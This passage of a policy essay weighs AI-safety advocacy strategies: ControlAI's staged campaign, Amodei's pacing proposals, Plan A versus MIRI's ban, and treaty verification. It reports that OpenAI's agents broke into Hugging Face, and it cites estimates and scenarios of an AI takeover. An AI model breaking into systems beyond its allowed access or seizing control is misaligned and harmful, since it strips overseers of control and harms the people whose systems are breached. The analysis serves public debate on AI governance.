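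When the critic pressed him on results, Alfour appealed to honesty instead. He said some people think it wrong to work in AI policy and believe in extinction risk without making that abundantly clear, whatever the consequences. He complained that AISI's report on trends in AI leaves extinction out although, he suggested, its staff may care about little else. This standard suits an adviser talking to a minister in private, but it is harder to apply to a government institute, whose staff disagree and whose reports carry authority because they stick to test results. If an AISI report included its authors' fears, ministers would learn more about the authors and might trust the measurements less.

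### Why the incrementalists waited

Amodei explains, as an insider, why people who feared catastrophe asked for so little. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missed the real risks. Anthropic instead asked for transparency laws, which would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, giving legislators the evidence to write precise rules later. It backed such laws in California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026 Amodei judged that the time for precise rules had come, and proposed compulsory outside testing for the largest models, with a government power to block any that failed.

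He supports his caution with the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. But the dilemma is at least as good an argument for acting early. Amodei partly concedes this when he says even the measures governments are now considering are at least a year behind the technology.

Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause letter is stronger. The models of the time were too weak to deceive anybody or act coherently on their own, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from extra time. He compares it to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He is probably right about research on the models, but researchers could have spent the time on other things. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander's guide to the AI Futures Project's proposal, estimates that equipment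 for monitoring activity in data centres would take one to two years to get ready. Researchers could have started building it in 2023 without a powerful model, and it would be useful to governments that wanted a treaty today.

Credibility is another reason to hold back. The French think tank's head says that purely campaigning organisations can only get so far in international institutions, and that officials invite the think tank partly because they see it as a serious body. A group that asks for a ban too early may not get another meeting. But some evidence suggests that organisations that hold back can benefit from others that don't. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer about Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, but the protests made insulation a far more prominent subject,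 and moderate groups then won changes in policy. If AI works the same way, insiders benefit from the presence of ban campaigners, and would lose some of that benefit if the public stopped telling the two groups apart. Rogers also warned that violence by a radical group can discredit a whole movement.

The best reason for partial measures is that they build capacity a ban would need. Amodei asks companies to admit resident evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, much as regulators place supervisors inside banks. Without them, he argues, nobody could verify a promise to slow down. An inspector who had spent two years inside Anthropic would also know where to look for a forbidden training run. But this capacity develops only if somebody insists on it, and Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators in September 2026, more than three years after CAIS's statement on extinction.

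### Political will as the bottleneck

The French think tank's head accepts that research matters but argues that governments could improve safety a great deal without new discoveries, and lack only the will to impose the measures. For example, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening is cheap, experts have recommended it for years, and the American AI Action Plan mentions it, yet no law requires it. Similarly, one rating gives the best AI company 35% for safety, but a company that adopted the best practices already in use among its rivals would score 59%.

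Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who contributed to Plan A, has estimated how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He put the risk at about 45% if the world carries on much as it does now. With a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown, he first put it at about 7%, and later at about 19%. These are guesses, but even the later figure implies that political will could remove more than half the risk.

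García Martínez makes a related case for advocacy from experience in Westminster, where few people have time to look for technical papers. García Martínez quotes another advocate's remark that a paper with extinction in its title does not make extinction less likely. That advocate counted 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, and estimated that American AI governance had more than three researchers for every person doing advocacy. The advocate ran an advocacy group in Washington, so the estimate may not be neutral, but the lobbyists outnumber ControlAI's staff many times over.

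By mid-2026 about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. The French think tank's head says the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. That can't be true of the whole period, because growth from about five to 40 in some 40 months is only three doublings, or one every 13 months. At the faster rate more than half of Congress would have raised the subject by the end of 2027, and at the slower one not until the middle of 2029. By the same count, only about three members had got as far as serious legislative proposals.

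The argument also raises a problem for ControlAI's method. In a study of doorstep campaigning, a ten-minute conversation shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. The think tank's head concludes that a single meeting with a minister's adviser achieves almost nothing and that officials have to hear the same message several times, from people who aren't working together. This fits García Martínez's experience that recruitment sped up when colleagues began to vouch for the campaign, but not Alfour's claim that persuasion is the easy step.

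The think tank's head thought campaigners shouldn't simply wait for an accident to persuade people, and predicted that no warning would be clear enough to convince officials in time. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials about hacking, but in meeting after meeting their concern went no further, and some asked whether it was all hype. Within weeks it emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the prediction looked too pessimistic. Amodei says the breach and the speed at which AI was improving AI convinced him that companies had to slow down. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

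Incrementalists can count this in their favour, since evidence changed an insider's mind after years of argument had not. But the breach didn't change everyone's mind. Sanders, whom MIRI had briefed months earlier, responded with a ban, Hawley opened an investigation, and the British government looked for inspection powers. Each went further in a direction they already favoured, which suggests that people's response to an accident depends largely on what they had heard beforehand.

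### Pausing, pacing and Plan A

By the autumn of 2026, pause advocates and insiders were using much of the same language. ControlAI's UK statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", and Amodei's June essay calls for "serious and binding regulation of AI". A member of the House of Lords could agree with both, so a signature on the statement doesn't show whether the signatory is closer to ControlAI or to Anthropic.

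Anthropic's rivals and their staff moved as well. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described ways to use such tools. The simplest is a compulsory temporary pause, enforced by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. A milder version would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies have to publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could start with almost no preparation.

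Plan A has even more in common with the ban campaigns. It depends on an agreement between the United States and China to track every chip and admit each other's inspectors to data centres, much as Scher and colleagues propose in MIRI's Agreement. Commentators describe the plan in different ways. Semafor calls it a "temporary pause of frontier AI research", Axios' *First look* (2026) says the group wants to slow everything down, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, call it an agreement to slow AI development.

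All three descriptions fit some stage of the plan. In the early 2030s, the two countries would together raise a shared ceiling on what AI may do. In the mid-2030s, they would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep these in sealed data centres, and have billions of them work on making superintelligence safe. In the scenario, this takes until 2040. MIRI's Agreement would stop much earlier, at a cap that many existing models exceed.

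The disagreement is mostly about how long a treaty can last. The nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, and the last Russian-American agreement limiting long-range warheads expired in 2026. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Its Plan A therefore allows roughly a decade for research. Scher and colleagues expect the research to take longer and would rather keep the ban in place than hurry it. Plan A would also require researchers to make their ideas public, whereas MIRI would forbid publishing the most dangerous ones. Still, the two positions are closer than these differences suggest. Plan A includes a shutdown, "Plan S", as an alternative, and in an online discussion one of the AI Futures Project team called Plan S a serious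 proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

Amodei is much further from the campaigns' position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. FLI's statement would keep superintelligence illegal until scientists agreed that it was safe, while Amodei would continue until he became convinced that it wasn't. People who agreed about the evidence could therefore still disagree about whether to proceed.

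The size of the steps matters just as much. Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model to make future ones more capable. Häggström (2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*), who wants development to stop, had already compared Amodei's first essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the slower speed to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, whereas Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project had suggested the same type of rule with a nine-month delay, about twenty times as long.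 Anthropic describes the wait as a first small step and an experiment.

Some critics care less about the speed of AI development than about who sets it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that an industry shouldn't police itself, and noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had welcomed Amodei's proposal and that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A rule that slows every company equally hurts the leader least. Amodei wants governments involved, but he also presents pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

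In November CAIS organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. CAIS had once published a statement that company heads were happy to sign, so it has moved away from them. But it has not come to support a ban. The signatories of the November statement ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and they could hardly have agreed on a ban.

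The AI Futures Project would not count as a ban campaign in every scenario. In its example of the United States acting alone, a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation lowers this to about 40% while keeping America ahead of China. With three leading companies, that means allowing each about a 1% risk per month. The project notes that aviation regulators allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The figures are only an illustration, but MIRI would not accept a policy that left a 40% chance of takeover. The AI Futures Project accepts it in the example because it assumes that China would otherwise go ahead. In Plan A, where China cooperates, the project would wait for very strong evidence before building superintelligence.

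### Regulation first, a ban later

The British statement asks for something insiders also want, so ControlAI was able to build a coalition that extends beyond supporters of its own cause. It is fair to ask whether ControlAI was candid in doing so, given how much it has emphasized other people's silence.

García Martínez defends compromise by comparing a campaign to a building permit application, in which the applicant should protect the parts that hold up the house and not lose the permit over a windowsill. García Martínez also warns that advocates who change their message to suit a listener will lose that listener's trust, and says they should never make an argument that others can't repeat. ControlAI's statement easily meets this standard of honesty, since ControlAI gave every parliamentarian the same words and published them. The permit comparison is less help in defending the statement,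 because it leaves out the ban, which ControlAI considers essential, while regulation is closer to a minor detail for the group.

Staged demands are normal in politics. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, takes hope from the campaign against slavery, which he says changed minds quickly. That campaign asked for less than many of its members wanted. In 1787 its founders set out to abolish the slave trade and left slavery itself for later, although one of them, Granville Sharp, thought this was a mistake. Parliament ended the trade in 1807 and slavery about three decades later. Slave owners had correctly warned all along that one would lead to the other, but few people today fault the abolitionists for starting with the smaller demand.

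An MP who voted to end the slave trade could foresee the demand to end slavery itself, because everybody knew what slavery was, but most of the parliamentarians ControlAI met had never heard of superintelligence. ControlAI's staff left the case for a prohibition to later conversations, so at least some lawmakers probably signed before anyone had explained to them that the group wanted a ban. ControlAI's strategy was public, but a parliamentarian with only a few staff is unlikely to research a small nonprofit before signing a four-sentence statement.

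Alfour sets a higher standard in his own essay, where he asks organisations to be honest with lawmakers about the risk of extinction "and the policies needed to address them". ControlAI's statement named the danger but left out the remedy. By his rule that is still an omission, though a smaller one than leaving out the danger, as the think tanks he attacks do. Lord Stevenson noticed the same habit when he teased Lord Hunt in the Lords for concealing the real purpose of a debate.

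The omission would be serious if signatories had felt tricked when they learned the rest. No signatory is known to have complained, though some may have felt tricked and would probably have kept quiet about it. Many presumably went on to sign September's letter calling for a ban. ControlAI could have avoided the question by adding a sentence to the campaign page saying that it believes superintelligence should be prohibited and that signatories need not agree. Fewer people would then have signed. In Canada, where the statement asks for a ban outright, far fewer of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed have signed so far, but the wording makes clear what they are signing.
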